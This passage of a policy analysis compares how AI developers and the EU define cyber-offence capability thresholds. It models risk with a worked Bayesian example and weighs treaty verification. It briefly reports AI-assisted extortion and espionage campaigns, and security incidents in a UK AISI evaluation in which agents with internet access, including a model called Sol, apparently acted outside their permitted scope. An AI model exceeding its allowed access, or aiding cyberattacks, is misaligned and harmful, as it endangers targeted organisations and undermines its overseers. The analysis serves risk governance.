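| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A person of unstated skill |
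| Amazon | Let someone find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | A person with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge |
| Magic, a maker of coding models | Cut the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold, among other tests | Mainly an expert |

Two attacks from 2025 show how much the choice matters. In one, a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations within a month. Someone who wanted to limit how much AI helps novices would see this as strong evidence that the model had crossed the line. The attack would count for much less under OpenAI's Critical level, because a person directed the campaign and the account mentions no zero-days.

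The other attack was the China-linked espionage campaign that used Claude. Jackson and colleagues report that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A threshold based on how much faster or cheaper experts can work would probably cover this campaign, but one that requires full autonomy might not, since people did the rest.

Full autonomy is the easiest of these abilities to test, because evaluators can give the model a target and leave it running. Measuring how much a model helps novices requires human volunteers. To test for Magic's tenfold saving, evaluators need to know what an expert would spend without AI, and that amount changes as ordinary hacking tools improve. Ease of testing may be one reason so many proposals focus on autonomous attacks, even though criminals can do a lot of damage with a model that only assists them.

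Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes and threat scenarios as well as abilities. One threshold covers a model that can find and exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders find and fix them, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. A model's status under this threshold can change when defenders or criminals change what they do, which is also a drawback of the Global Call's example about patching. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI relied on a basic refusal policy for cyber risks, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without defining a threshold.

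The EU has not chosen between these approaches. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The risk covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks possible, either by lowering the barriers for attackers or by increasing the damage. This includes automation and help for both novices and experts. The code doesn't set a score that a model must stay below. Developers define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable, be based on capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

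OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the code and California's law. The top of its three cyber tiers repeats the definition of Critical. Astra has reached that tier, so OpenAI seems to need a fourth, unless the fuller document behind the summary already has one.

The summary also adopts California's $1 billion measure of severe harm, although the Preparedness Framework's figure is at least 200 times higher. Both documents use the same ability to mark the top level, so that level can't be closely tied to any particular amount of harm.

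### Combining uncertain evidence

Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to rest on estimates of risk, with test scores as only part of the evidence. They would make these estimates with Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram. Analysts can enter benchmark results, experts' findings and reports of real attacks, then update the estimate when they learn more. The paper applies the method to phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money.

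A small example with invented numbers shows one step. An analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model can break into hardened systems by itself. A capable model passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and a less capable one passes 10 per cent of the time by luck or because it has seen the answers. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be capable and 18 of those would pass, while 8 of the other 80 would pass too. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable is therefore

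18 / (18 + 8) ≈ 69%

The next point in the diagram is whether somebody uses the model in a major attack within a year. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent if the model is capable and 1 per cent if it isn't. The overall risk was 1.8 per cent before the test and is 0.69 × 5% + 0.31 × 1%, or about 3.8 per cent, after it. A regulator with a limit of 3 per cent would now restrict the model.

A more sceptical analyst might have started with a 5 per cent chance that the model was capable. After the same test result, she would put the risk at about 2.3 per cent and not restrict the model. If the model then passed another, independent test of the same quality, both analysts would put the risk above 4 per cent and agree to restrict it.

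So the method can lead people to agree when there is enough good evidence. It works less well if two tests share a weakness, such as using flaws already in the training data, because the second result adds little. The 5 per cent and 1 per cent figures are even harder to establish, since they depend on what criminals and defenders will do.

Jackson and colleagues call their method a practical way to turn broad worries into things people can measure, and don't claim to have found a definitive threshold. Governments could use it to decide when to look more closely at a model. But if a treaty were based on it, rival states would argue about the probabilities, and each would have a reason to choose low ones for its own companies.

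### Whether states could use such a line

Evaluators can apply a capability threshold before a model harms anyone. Nearly four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model might be Critical, whereas the $10 billion estimate of NotPetya's damage came more than a year after the attack. Evaluators also don't have to predict which hospitals someone else's code will reach.

However, defenders also want the ability that made Astra Critical. When the model found two unknown flaws in V8, OpenAI began reporting them so the maintainers could fix them. If a treaty had forbidden the model, those flaws would have stayed unfixed until somebody else found them. Even with restricted access, OpenAI expected its launch safeguards to cause legitimate users more trouble than it wanted in the long run.

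States in a treaty would also have to keep replacing the tests. Once the software flaws used in a test are public, a later model may learn the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. The states would have to agree each time that the new test was as hard as the old one.

Sharing the results would be harder, because the proof that a model is Critical is a set of working exploits for software that people rely on. American inspectors who checked a Chinese model's results would learn how to break into systems that American agencies might want to enter, and Chinese inspectors would learn the same from an American model. Governments could share only the scores, or wait until the software makers had fixed the flaws, but then each would have to trust a figure it couldn't check. They could also test models on mock systems, but success there is weaker evidence that a model could break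 into real ones.

The tests themselves can cause harm. In the earlier UK AISI test that included Sol, evaluators gave agents live internet access to download tools, but permission to attack only a simulated network. Investigators identified 19 events, of which OpenAI attributes two to Sol and the rest to another company's models. On 1 October, UK AISI described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. A treaty that required more countries to run such tests would also have to set security rules for the laboratories.

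Washington and Beijing could avoid much of this by exchanging testing methods, as Bessent said he expected them to do. Each could then test its own companies' models by a method both understood, without handing over a model or an exploit. But each government would still need a reason to report honestly that one of its best models had failed.

A flat ban on models at the Critical level would now require OpenAI to withdraw products it already sells. Governments would more easily accept a conditional rule, such as one that bars developers from releasing such a model without outside testing and a way to limit its strongest functions to vetted users. Regulators would then have to judge whether each company's vetting was good enough. But a developer that posted a model's weights for anyone to download could not limit those functions to vetted users, so the rule would in effect ban such releases.
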